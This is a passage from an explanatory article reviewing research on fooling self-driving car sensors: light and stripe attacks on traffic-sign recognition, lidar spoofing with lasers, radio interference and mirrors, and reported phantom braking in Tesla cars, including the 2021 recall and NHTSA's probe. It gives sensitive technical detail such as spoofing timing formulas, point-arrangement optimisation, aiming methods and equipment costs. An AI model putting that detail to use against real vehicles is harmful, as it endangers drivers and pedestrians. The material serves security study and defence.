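Given 1,024 pixels at one metre, the formula allows 64 at four metres and about 41 at five. The researchers used only 16 and 4 at these distances, so part of the decline in their results may be due to their choice of much coarser pictures rather than to the optics.

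The test also favoured the attacker because the researchers cut the patch out of the frame and passed it to the classifier, whereas a car's detector would first have to find it. In one example, YOLOv3, a widely used research detector, did find a projected stop sign unaided. The outdoor figures cover only changes to real signs, and at noon every attempt failed. On a moving car, the attacker would also have to keep the beam on the lens, and Man and colleagues accept that without accurate tracking the false image would appear only sporadically.

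An attacker who can touch the car has easier options. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), a cyan patch on the front camera of a Tesla Model X made the car's display show a red traffic light as green.

### Stripes in the sensor's readout

Most car cameras expose each frame one row at a time, from top to bottom, so a lamp that changes colour during the frame tints some rows differently from others. If a sensor takes 30 milliseconds to expose 1,000 rows, a colour change after 15 milliseconds appears about halfway down the image. When a lamp flickers faster than about 50 to 90 times a second, people see steady light, but the camera records coloured stripes.

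Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used this effect in a system called GhostStripe. Their lamp lit a real stop sign, and the stripes made the software mistake it for a different sign. The system has to track the approaching car and adjust the lamp's flicker, or the stripes drift across the sign and the readings keep changing. In a version that lets the attacker choose the false reading, the attacker also needs physical access to the car to clip a sensor to the camera's power cable.

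The simpler version caused a misreading in 81.5% of frames on average when the researchers knew the inner workings of the classifier, and in 73.4% when they could only run it. The abstract's success rate of "up to 94%" comes from the best run. Speeds between 10 and 30 km/h made no noticeable difference, but the version that aimed for a chosen reading worked better at close range, succeeding in 47% of frames where the camera first captured the sign and in more than 80% within 25 metres.

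Stripes cannot create a sign on an empty roadside. The detector located the real sign as accurately as before, and only its label changed. A wrong label can still produce a phantom, in the sense that the system reports a sign that isn't there. In a stationary test at 16 metres, the classifier read an 80 km/h sign as a stop sign in 99.6% of frames. The rate was 10.9% when the researchers did not know the classifier's inner workings.

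*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) summarises an earlier attack in which a laser aimed at a car's camera made a green traffic light appear red or a red one appear green. Creating the false red was easier, but the attacker had to track the car and synchronise the laser with its camera.

Test conditions differed too much for a direct comparison of the success rates:

| Experiment | Where the false image enters | Target | Conditions | Result |
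|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nassi and colleagues | Printed surface | Mobileye 630 PRO | Closed car park, following another car; speed and lighting not reported | False limits of 30 and 50 km/h |
| Ma and colleagues | Printed surface | Research detectors | Various distances, angles and light conditions | False sign in 83.3% of tests on average |
| *SLAP* | Light on a real sign | Four research models | 18 to 7 m, 10–15 km/h, shortly before sunset | Sign hidden in 77% to 100% of frames, depending on the model |
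| Man and colleagues | Lens | Research classifier | 4 m, outdoors | Real sign changed in 0% of trials at noon, 51% at dusk and 43% at night |
| Guo and colleagues | Sensor readout | Research classifier | 32 to 10 m, about 10 km/h, daylight | Real sign changed to a chosen one in about 83% of frames on average |

### Tests on four cars

In a study published at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The three attacks they tested use printed patterns to hide a stop sign or speed-limit sign from detection software. They designed each pattern using research detectors and then tried it on the cars, whose software is closed to outsiders.

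The code for the attacks was not public, so the researchers rebuilt them. They drove each car past each pattern three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, two succeeded, both hiding a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. Poor copying is unlikely to explain the 28 failures, because on research detectors one rebuilt attack did better than the original and the other two came within three percentage points of the originals.

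The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for patterns tried on unfamiliar software. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from an attack with a reported rate of 18.9%.

Three runs per combination are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. But the attacks failed in 84 of 90 runs overall, which leaves little doubt that they do not work on cars in general.

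### How memory favours a false sign

The researchers suspected that the cars' memory was one reason for the failures. They parked each car in front of a sign, left it visible for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. The fourth had dropped the sign from its memory within 20 seconds.

As with split-second phantoms, an attack that creates a false sign then has to succeed only once, while one that hides a real sign has to succeed every time. If the approach consists of *m* stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and the attack works in each with probability *x*, the chance of hiding a real sign is *x*ᵐ. The chance of creating a false one follows the earlier formula for at least one success. With five stretches and a probability of 50% in each, the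 attacker has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of creating one.

An average success rate over all frames doesn't show this difference. An attack that never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half has an average of 50%. Against a car with such a memory, it will always succeed if it is meant to create a false sign and never succeed if it is meant to hide a real one.

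Wang and colleagues applied the calculation to a pair of attacks from the same earlier paper, using measurements on research detectors. When the attacker knew the detector, hiding a stop sign looked about three times as effective as creating one, measured frame by frame. Once the calculation included memory, hiding a sign succeeded in 45% of approaches and creating one in 88%. On detectors the attacker did not know, hiding succeeded in 12% and creating in 64%.

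The researchers calculated these figures from a formula and did not show the four cars any false signs. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, although a detector that rejects a poster at 30 metres will often reject it at 25 metres for the same reason. The real advantage of a false sign is probably smaller than calculated.

If a car remembers the signs it detects, a lens reflection that appears only sporadically could be enough to plant a false sign. GhostStripe, which makes a car read one sign as another, worked poorly at long range and well at short range. It is therefore more likely to succeed if the car updates a speed limit as it approaches the sign than if it keeps its first reading.

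The effect of a false speed limit sign in an advertisement on a bus is harder to predict. The cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign, and a car following a bus does not pass the sign on it. But if the software stores the sign as a fixed point on the road, the car will reach that point a moment later and may display the false limit. Neither paper reports a test of this.

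### From research detectors to cars on sale

Tests on research detectors give good evidence about the physical part of an attack, because flare arises in the lens and stripes in the sensor, whatever software analyses the picture. Guo and colleagues used a camera from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo system, so their stripes should appear in pictures from any car with that camera and similar exposure settings. But they trained their own classifier on German signs, and another model could classify the same striped picture differently.

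A success rate from a research detector is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on a production car, and can be too high or too low. Most of the attacks in the NDSS study did far worse on cars than in the laboratory, but patterns that had seldom worked on unfamiliar research models fooled the one vulnerable car every time, so a low laboratory rate does not show that a particular car is safe. Drivers cannot check whether theirs is the vulnerable model, because the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to name it.

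Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the total sales of five brands, but had tested one model from each of four brands. Different models of one brand may use different cameras or software, so the true share could be much lower.

There is little direct evidence on whether false signs fool production cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, but it altered speed-limit signs rather than hiding new signs in other images. Among later studies of printed patterns that hide or create signs, Wang and colleagues found only two that included a commercial car. Each study tested one vehicle and tried each attack once.

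Ma and colleagues report the strongest result, a 97% success rate for their logo-like patterns on the sign readers of two leading car brands. This rate is for creating signs, so it does not conflict with the NDSS study's much lower 6.7% for hiding them. The difference fits the memory argument. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so a repeat by another group, on more models, would be especially useful. Ma and colleagues also report unnecessary emergency stops in 100% of cases, but on a simulation platform. Among these experiments with signs, only the Tesla billboard test showed a production car braking.

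## Experiments that create false objects in lidar

As Charlie Miller argued, a lidar would probably have ignored the pedestrian projected onto the road in 2020, but lidar can also detect objects that aren't there. A roadside laser or a pane of glass can create points where there is nothing.

### How arrival time becomes distance

After each pulse, a lidar waits a fixed time for the echo. On the Velodyne VLP-16, a common research sensor, this listening window lasts about 667 nanoseconds, according to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). That is long enough for light to reach an object up to 100 metres away and return. If light of the right wavelength crosses the detection threshold during the window, the sensor records a point in the direction it fired, even if the light came from another source.

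Delaying an attacker's pulse by 10 nanoseconds moves the false point 1.5 metres farther from the sensor. A colour filter does not stop the pulse, because the attacker can use a laser of the same wavelength as the sensor's. Manufacturers could narrow the angle from which the receiver accepts light, but Cao and colleagues point out that this also reduces the sensor's range and sensitivity.

The simplest attack is a relay. A device at distance *D* receives the sensor's pulse, waits for a time *δ* and sends a pulse back:

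apparent distance = *D* + *c* × *δ* / 2

Since the delay cannot be negative, the false points are always farther from the lidar than the device is. If the device is 10 metres from the lidar, a delay of 100 nanoseconds creates a point at 25 metres, but the device cannot create a point at 5 metres.

To create a nearer point, the attacker has to anticipate the next pulse. If the sensor fires at a fixed interval *T*, a device that waits for almost the whole interval can make its light arrive shortly after the next firing:

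apparent distance = *D* + *c* × (*δ* − *T*) / 2

When *δ* is slightly shorter than *T*, the second term is negative and the point appears in front of the device. This works only if the firing times are predictable, and many newer sensors randomise them.

The predictable firing schedule also gives an attacker some control over the direction in which a false point appears. The VLP-16 rotates while firing 16 lasers at different vertical angles in a fixed order, so the arrival time of a false pulse determines the point's height and bearing as well as its distance. This control is limited because the light must still enter the receiver from wherever the attacker's device stands.

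Cao and colleagues credit Petit and colleagues (2015) with the relay attack and Shin and colleagues (2017) with creating points nearer to the lidar than the spoofing device. Shin's team produced at most ten points, in a single horizontal line. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists both experiments at very short range, 1 metre for Petit and 5 metres for Shin. The experiments established that a lidar accepts light from an outside source, but they produced only a few false points rather than a false object.

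### Why injected points were not enough

Cao and colleagues tested whether injected points would make driving software report an obstacle. With improved equipment, they created about 100 false points on a VLP-16, spread over all 16 vertical angles and 8 degrees horizontally. They could produce about 60 of these reliably.

The researchers fired the laser only indoors. To simulate an attack on the road, they added the false points to lidar data that Baidu's Apollo team had recorded in Sunnyvale, California, with a more detailed 64-laser sensor. They then ran the combined data through Apollo's perception software. They wanted the software to detect a false obstacle about 5 metres in front of the car, close enough to require an immediate response.

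The researchers replayed the points from the earlier attack and from their own, but the software detected no obstacle. It also detected none when they placed their own points at 100 different angles around the car, or when they generated 100 random arrangements of 160 points each, all 4 to 6 metres away. The last failure is the most informative, because 160 points is more than their laser could inject.

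The attempts failed partly because the false points lacked the width and density of anything the detector had learned to recognise. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 20 degrees of the view from 5 metres away, whereas 8 degrees at that distance covers only 0.7 metres. A real vehicle nearby can also return as many as a thousand points.

### Searching for an arrangement that works

The team then looked for arrangements that exploited the detector's weaknesses. Apollo's software divides the ground around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell with eight features, such as their number, brightness and greatest height. A trained model uses these features to estimate each cell's "objectness", the probability that it belongs to an obstacle, and its "positiveness", the confidence of the detection. The software groups cells whose objectness exceeds 0.5 and discards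 groups whose average positiveness is below 0.1.

A false obstacle therefore needs high values of both scores at the chosen position. The researchers expressed this as a quantity to minimise:

loss = sum over all cells of *m* × (1 − positiveness × objectness)

The weight *m* is greatest at the target position and falls off around it. A cell contributes nothing to the loss if both its scores are 1. The search could only rotate a recorded group of points around the sensor, move it nearer or further, and stretch its height, so that the laser could produce the result.

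An ordinary optimiser, which reduces the loss in small steps, often got stuck on an arrangement of points that was slightly better than similar ones but still failed. The researchers improved the search by starting it from many positions across the target area. This raised the average success rate for attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the rate reached about 75%.

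An attack succeeded if the software reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in a single frame. All 300 test frames came from one 30-second drive. The team also applied each successful arrangement of points to the next 15 frames, about a second and a half of driving. With 60 points, the arrangements worked in more than 75% of these later frames on average. Only about 75% of the original frames yielded a successful arrangement, so an attack prepared for a randomly chosen frame would work in a given later frame a little over half the time.

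Sixty false points passed for a vehicle when 160 random ones did not, partly because the software merged the false points with real reflections from the ground. It did so because it summarised the points in a flat grid, which discards much of the information about their height. In one case, 20 injected points became an obstacle of 283 points. The software classified all the successful false obstacles as vehicles, although the researchers had not aimed for any particular class.

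The attack thus relied on a specific weakness in Apollo's processing, and Cao and colleagues suggest removing ground reflections before detection. They expect other detectors to be vulnerable too, because none had been trained on injected points. This is plausible, but they tested only Apollo and had full access to its model. An attacker without such access would first have to reverse-engineer the software or find arrangements of points that work on several detectors.

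### What the simulated car did

The researchers fed the altered data into Apollo's simulator to see how a false obstacle would affect driving decisions. When an obstacle appeared in front of a moving car, the car slowed from 43 km/h to a stop within one second. When one appeared in front of a car waiting at a red light, the car did not move when the light turned green. Apollo can drive around a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs at least 15 metres to do so.

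Stopping from 43 km/h in one second, as the simulated car did, requires a deceleration of about 1.2 times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. The simulator does not model the car's physics, so the simulated car moves exactly as the software plans. The test therefore shows that the planner would order an emergency stop, but it does not measure how quickly a real car would stop.

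The researchers also built the simulated sequences only from frames in which the attack had succeeded, so the tracking software was never tested on frames in which the attack failed. A stationary car is a more plausible target, because the attacker can take time to aim and keep trying. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they had not shown that anyone could aim precisely enough at a moving car.

Later equipment has made it less important for attackers to find a clever arrangement of false points. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent attacks can replace nearly all the points within an 80-degree field of view, ten times the width that Cao's team achieved. With that many points, an attacker can try to imitate a wall or a whole vehicle.

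*ATLAS* (2026) tests detectors against this kind of attack without using a laser. It takes the lidar returns of real vehicles from Waymo's public recordings and inserts them into other scenes, where they stay fixed to the road as the car drives past. It also calculates which surfaces the false vehicle would hide from the sensor. The test is demanding, but it assumes that an attacker can reproduce a recorded vehicle almost perfectly, which is the hardest part of carrying out the attack on a real road.

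### Aiming at a moving car

Sato and colleagues reported that earlier laser attacks on moving targets had worked only at speeds up to 5 km/h and from distances up to 15 metres. Aiming was one of the main obstacles. An error of one degree moves the beam by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres, and the sensor is only a few centimetres across. Software that searched ordinary camera images for the sensor located it at 5 metres but not at 10.

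The team solved the problem by using an infrared camera to find the lidar, whose infrared pulses appear bright to the camera. Their system tracked a car driving at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. They assumed a straight, flat road and knew the sensor's height in advance, so the system only had to turn from side to side. Both assumptions are easier to meet on a private test road than in hilly city traffic, though long flat stretches are common on fast roads.

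In the injection test, the researchers created a false wall at a fixed place on the road in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The car carried a VLP-32c. *Navigating Threats* classes this sensor, like Cao's VLP-16, as first-generation. The attack requires a sensor that fires on a predictable schedule, as the VLP-32c does. The width in the table is calculated from the reported angle at the middle of each distance range.

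| Distance from car to false wall | Average number of false points | Angle covered | Approximate width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° | 3.0 m |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° | 6.4 m |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° | 6.2 m |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° | 4.6 m |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° | 1.7 m |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° | 0.4 m |

The wall was widest and densest at the distances that matter for braking. It shrank as the car came close, probably in part because a roadside device is further to the side of the car's view at short range. A real wall would fill more of the view as the car approached, so the shrinking could reveal the attack, but by then the car would already have had to decide whether to brake.

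Sato and colleagues conclude that hard braking would be inevitable. Their test does not quite establish this, because a person was driving and they reported how many false points appeared, not how any driving software responded.

They tested that response separately, on a small self-driving vehicle controlled by the open-source software Autoware. The researchers injected a false wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, the fastest speed the test road allowed. The vehicle stopped in front of the wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

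This is much stronger evidence than Cao's simulation because a physical vehicle stopped for something that existed only in its lidar data. The result is consistent with Cao's finding that injected points alone fail to fool a learned detector, since the vehicle's software did not use a trained model. It grouped nearby points and treated any sufficiently dense cluster as an object. The false wall also had many times more points than Cao's false vehicles. A car with a newer sensor and a learned detector would be considerably harder to stop this way.

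### Why the main results concern removal

Most of the 2025 study concerns removal attacks. Its best-known figures, 60 km/h and a success rate of at least 96%, come from the removal tests and do not apply to phantoms.

In the main test, a pedestrian stood two metres beside the lane while a car approached with a newer lidar on its roof. The laser flooded the sensor with pulses so that it could no longer pick out the true echoes. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian in all frames from 70 to 30 metres, and in 96% of frames between 30 and 20 metres. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian every time between 30 and 10 metres. The researchers made four runs at each speed and found no sign that higher speeds made the attack less effective.

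The distance of 20 metres matters because a car at 60 km/h needs about that much road to stop, excluding reaction time. If the pedestrian had been in the lane and lidar had been the only sensor, the car would have detected them too late. In a slower test with Autoware, the vehicle drove into an inflatable car at 5 km/h, although it normally stopped 7 metres short of it.

The same flooding has little effect on most sensors with pulse fingerprinting, so the team developed a stronger version that concentrates its pulses on the part of the scan containing the target. Against one such sensor, it hid the pedestrian in every frame beyond 40 metres at 60 km/h. Between 30 and 20 metres, the success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of frames at that distance even without the attack. If a success meant only that the detector missed the pedestrian, the attack may have had no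 effect in that range.

Removal is easier than injection because it requires less precision. To place a false wall, the attacker must make each pulse arrive at a particular moment, which timing randomisation makes practically impossible. To hide an object, the attacker only has to keep the sensor from selecting the right echo, and a dense stream of badly timed pulses can do that. The injection results therefore apply to older sensors, while the removal results extend to newer ones.

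Researchers also have a safety reason to concentrate on hiding real objects. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes this as the more dangerous attack because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. But Sato and colleagues note that creating a false object may cause hard braking even if it succeeds for only a few frames, an advantage it also has with road signs.

Cost and secrecy probably limit these attacks more than physics does. In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues list $2,300 for the device and about $10,000 for general laboratory instruments, plus considerable engineering work. They informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies developing automated driving before publication. They acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have undisclosed countermeasures. Because their demonstration used an open-source test vehicle, it cannot show how a Waymo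 would respond.

### Interference through the electronics

Strong radio waves can also disturb a lidar by interfering with its circuits. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) aimed electromagnetic interference at lidar sensors and affected three parts: the circuit that receives the laser echo, the sensors that monitor the device's own condition, and the mechanism that steers the beam. The interference could add false points, remove real ones, distort the point cloud or switch the lidar off. They demonstrated the attack in simulated and real-world experiments on five commercial lidars.

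A better optical filter would not defend against this attack, because the radio signal enters through the wiring. Radio waves spread out and weaken with distance much faster than a focused laser beam, so an attacker at the roadside would need far more power than one beside the sensor to produce the same effect.

### False points that mislead the car about its own position

An injected wall can also cause errors in the car's estimated position, even if it isn't mistaken for an obstacle. Many self-driving systems estimate the car's position by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. If the buildings around the car appear one metre further back than in the previous scan, the software calculates that the car has moved forward one metre. False points that shift from scan to scan can therefore make the software calculate a movement that never happened.

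Earlier attacks of this kind, which injected a curved wall at a fixed distance, worked mainly in places with few distinctive features. On a city street, thousands of correct matches outweighed the false ones. Nagata and colleagues strengthened the attack by injecting flat walls or corners, which shift the estimate consistently in one direction, and by moving them towards and away from the car. The movement must be moderate because matching software discards pairs of points that are too far apart.

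In simulations and real-world experiments on four positioning systems, this method misled the software more than earlier ones did, even in surroundings with many features. The attacker still has to know the vehicle's route and the type of lidar. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which a positioning error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, could take a car out of its lane.

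They also propose comparing the lidar's estimate with readings from the car's motion and wheel-rotation sensors, which a laser cannot affect, and report that this detects the errors with over 90% accuracy. The comparison protects the car's estimate of its position, but it would not detect a false wall that stays still relative to the road.

### False returns without a transmitter

Lidars also produce sensor ghosts in ordinary traffic. Glass, wet roads and glossy car bodies can act as mirrors for laser pulses. A rough surface scatters light in all directions, so some of it returns to the sensor from almost any angle, but a smooth surface reflects most of the light in one direction. If the reflected light then hits another object, it can return to the sensor along the same bent path.

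The sensor still calculates distance as though the light had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is at distance *a* from the sensor and the reflected object is at distance *b* from the mirror, then:

apparent distance = *a* + *b*

When a lidar pulse reaches an object by way of a mirror, the sensor places the object in the direction of the mirror, at a distance equal to the whole path from sensor to mirror to object. If a shop window is 5 metres away and a van stands 4 metres from the glass along the reflected path, the lidar records a van 9 metres away, behind the window. The false van has the shape of the real one because each of its points is the mirror image of a real point.

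Because the parked van and the shop window are both still, the false van is too, and tracking will not filter it out. If the glass reflects the car itself, the false object moves. When a car drives straight towards a glass wall at 8 km/h, its mirror image approaches from the other side at 8 km/h, so the closing speed is 16 km/h.

A mirror image always lies behind the reflecting surface as seen from the car. A shop window beside a straight road therefore creates false objects behind the shopfront, where they seldom matter. But at a junction, a reflecting surface on the corner can stand between the car and the road it is about to enter, so a false object can appear on the planned path. Mirror images from a wet road usually appear below ground level, where software can easily discard them.

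Another car's lidar can also cause false points. Within each cycle, the VLP-16 fires a pulse every 2,304 nanoseconds and detects returns for 667 of them, so a pulse from another lidar that arrives at a random moment has about a 29% chance of being detected. If it is, it produces a point anywhere up to 100 metres away. If two such points lie in the same direction, the chance that they are within a metre of each other is about 2%. Random interference therefore produces scattered points much more often than clusters that look like objects.

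Two sensors of the same model may interfere less randomly. They fire at almost the same rate, so their false points can drift slowly in distance. Sato and colleagues note that pulse fingerprinting and timing randomisation were originally meant to stop lidars from interfering with one another rather than to block attackers.

Spray and exhaust create a different kind of error, in which the lidar correctly measures the distance to real droplets but the detector mistakes them for a solid object. Droplets thrown up by a lorry reflect part of a laser pulse, while the rest travels on to whatever lies behind them. The sensor may then receive a weak early echo and a stronger late one from the same pulse, and the point it records depends on which echo it keeps. Exhaust has a similar effect in cold air, when its water vapour condenses into a visible cloud.

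### Outdoor tests with mirrors

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) attacked a car's lidar by using mirrors to deliberately create the kind of reflections that otherwise occur by accident. They set up ordinary flat mirrors, costing about $60 in total, in a closed car park and tested a car with a modern 128-laser lidar on its roof. The attacker needs no electronics or access to the car's software, but must know roughly where the car will drive.

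The team put two, four or six mirror tiles, each 30 centimetres square, at the edge of a junction and drove towards them at 8 km/h from about 20 metres away. False points appeared behind the mirrors in every trial, and a larger mirror area produced more of them. Autoware's learned detector reported an unknown object with low confidence for two tiles, a car with 65% confidence for four, and a car with 74% confidence for six. Six tiles cover just over half a square metre, far less than the side of a car.

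The researchers then let Autoware drive the car, a Kia Soul, towards the six-tile mirror at 8 km/h. The car stopped for the false object, at a point that depended on the mirror's angle. At 30 degrees, the object appeared only when the car was a few metres away, and the car stopped abruptly. At 45 degrees, the car stopped early in the turn, and at 60 degrees it stopped before the turn began.

Like the laser test with the false wall, this experiment made a physical vehicle stop. It used a newer sensor and a learned detector, so it is more relevant to current cars, but the speed was lower. The researchers report what happened "in every successful attack" but not how many attempts failed, so the test does not give a success rate.

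They also used a mirror to hide a traffic cone, and the cone disappeared from the point cloud at every angle they tried. The car was stationary, and the mirror stood between it and the cone, 4 metres away. The mirror was also a solid obstacle, so the lidar effectively missed two objects. A camera or radar might still have detected either of them.

### The simulated collisions

The rear-end collisions in the paper happened only in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The team used the outdoor measurements to build formulas for the number and position of the false points, then inserted matching points into a simulated car's lidar data as the car approached a junction. The car braked from just over 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and the car behind hit it. This happened with all three mirror arrangements in the published results, which produced about 200, 55 and 25 false points.

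Whether such braking causes a collision depends heavily on the car behind. At 25 km/h, a follower that takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 10 metres before it starts to brake. If both cars brake equally hard, a gap longer than this prevents the collision. The simulated follower used only basic rules for keeping its distance, so three collisions out of three do not show that real drivers would crash every time.

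The simulated car also seems to have been unusually easy to stop. It braked for about 25 points, whereas Apollo's detector ignored random arrangements of 160 points in Cao's experiments, although the two systems differ in many ways.

One of the formulas also fails at 45 degrees, one of the three mirror angles tested. It makes the sideways position of the false object proportional to the tangent of twice the mirror's angle, and the tangent of 90 degrees is undefined. The paper nevertheless reports an almost perfect fit to the measurements at 45 degrees. The researchers may have measured the angle differently or misprinted the formula, but nobody could reproduce the simulation from the formula as it stands. The outdoor results do not depend on this formula.

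Fingerprinting and timing randomisation make it harder for a laser attacker to imitate a lidar's pulses. A mirror, however, returns the sensor's own pulse, with the correct pattern and at a physically possible time, so neither defence rejects it. *MirrorGuard* (2026) therefore tries to remove the false points in software after the sensor has accepted them.

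## False detections on public roads

Cars also detect false objects on public roads when no one is trying to fool them. Since 2020, Tesla owners have posted videos of their cars reacting to the moon, a restaurant sign and other harmless things. Tesla and NHTSA have received more than 25,000 reports of cars that slowed suddenly with nothing ahead.

### Four errors that owners reported

Three of the best-known errors appear to involve a feature that Tesla released in early 2020 to make its cars stop at traffic lights and stop signs. Owners have to switch it on. According to the *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* page of Tesla's owner's manual, the feature is in beta and uses GPS data as well as the cameras. It slows the car for every traffic light it detects, even a green one, so a single false light can slow the car.

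Business Insider's *Tesla's Autopilot confused a Burger King sign for a stop sign* (2020) reports a case from a YouTube video of 10 May 2020. As the car comes over a hill, the driver predicts that it will try to stop for a Burger King sign. He says it announces a stop "over and over again, and then it figures it out". Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) reports that the car began to slow on a 40 mph road and then carried on, and that Tesla fixed the error in a later software update.

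Later accounts described this slowing as a stop. Burger King used the video in an advertisement, and The Next Web wondered whether to believe the campaign. In the AI-generated summary of OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), the car slows down and stops. Nassi and colleagues also wrote that the car "slowed to a stop" in introducing their 2022 attack, which used printed advertisements. Press descriptions of the original video support only the claim that the car slowed.

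In July 2021 another owner posted a video in which his car repeatedly identified a low, yellow moon as a yellow traffic light. The mistake is understandable in a single frame, because the moon appears about half a degree wide, the same as a 30-centimetre signal lamp 33 metres away. But a car on a motorway covers half that distance in about half a second, which would double the apparent width of a real lamp without changing that of the moon.

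It is unclear how much this car slowed down. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* notes that the speed on the car's screen does not appear to change, and the owner described a slight hesitation rather than firm braking. A second owner replied with a video of the same error, so it was not limited to one car.

The best-documented case is a billboard that Andy Weedman, a Model 3 owner, identified in April 2021. His car kept braking on the same stretch of road, and after a few drives he noticed a roadside advertisement with a stop sign on it. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the advertisement reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed the sign next to a giant police officer. Weedman posted a photograph and then a video. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*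 describes the car in the video slowing from 35 mph to a full stop in the middle of the road.

Repeated stops in one place are much better evidence than a single stop, but they do not quite prove that the picture was the cause. The feature also uses GPS data, and an error tied to that location could have the same effect. Covering the billboard for one drive would have shown whether the picture was responsible. Weedman's explanation is still the most likely, especially since researchers had already stopped a Tesla with a stop sign on a television.

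The fourth case, in Sydney in September 2020, involved a picture of the radio presenter Ben Fordham on the side of a bus. According to Automotive World's *The limits of computer vision are coming into sharp focus*, David Jones, host of the video channel EEVBlog, said his car's Autopilot mistook the picture for a pedestrian and stopped. EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020) relies on a tweet reporting that the car kept stopping because Autopilot predicted that Fordham would step out from behind the bus. B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* generalises one owner's experience to "Tesla cars". The car may also have been reacting to the bus itself as a solid object, as with the television in the 2020 test.

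A single video can prove that an error is possible with one car's software in one place, as when the screen shows a traffic light where there is only the moon. A video is weaker evidence about braking, because it may not show the pedals or everything else in the car's path. It also can't show how often the error happens, because drivers don't post the thousands of drives past a Burger King in which nothing goes wrong. Confirmation by a second owner, or on a second drive, adds far more than another article about the same clip. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* lists three reports of the moon case, but one is the owner's post and another is a press article based on it.

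### The recall of October 2021

Phantom braking can happen even when a car detects only real objects. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars that had braked, or might brake, because their software misjudged the speed of real vehicles.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) traces the fault to an update the company sent late on Saturday 23 October to owners testing an early version of FSD. When a car woke from a standby mode with one of its two chips asleep, the chips could fail to communicate properly. The neural networks that process the video then ran irregularly and could assign a negative velocity to other vehicles.

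Even when the software detects a real object in the right place, an error in the object's speed can trigger automatic emergency braking. If a car 40 metres ahead travels at the same speed as the car behind it, the closing speed is zero and the software predicts no collision. If the software wrongly calculates a closing speed of 20 metres a second, the predicted time to collision drops to two seconds.

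The next morning, owners reported false warnings and emergency braking. Tesla disabled these functions or restored older software, and by the evening its engineers could reproduce the fault at will. The company began sending a correction on Monday. When it filed its report on 29 October, all but 17 of the cars had the corrected software, and it knew of no crashes.

Tesla could find the cause within a day because the fault began with one update on a known group of cars. The complaints about the Model 3 and Model Y that NHTSA was then beginning to receive had no such obvious starting point.

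### The investigation of 695,000 cars

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars on 16 February 2022. It first estimated that the evaluation covered 416,000 cars and later raised the estimate to 695,000. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), drivers complained that their cars braked at highway speeds without warning, at random and often several times in one drive.

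The agency dated its closing document 29 June 2026 and announced the closure on 2 July. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a typical complaint in which the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was engaged, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane that could explain the slowdown. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

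NHTSA distinguishes these slowdowns from automatic emergency braking, which comes with visible and audible warnings. The October recall therefore concerned a different fault, although a driver could reasonably call both phantom braking.

NHTSA gave three main reasons for closing the case. The slowdowns had not changed the cars' position in their lanes, they had not reduced the gap to the following car enough to cause a collision, and new complaints had almost stopped. The agency identified no crashes or injuries and required no action from Tesla. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, and that it could take further action if warranted.

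| Date or period | Complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2021 | 99 in total |
| By 16 February 2022 | 314 in total |
| By 4 May 2022 | 758 in total |
| During 2024 | 45 |
| During 2025 | 19 |
| 2026, until the closure | 3 |
| By the closure | 1,182 in total |

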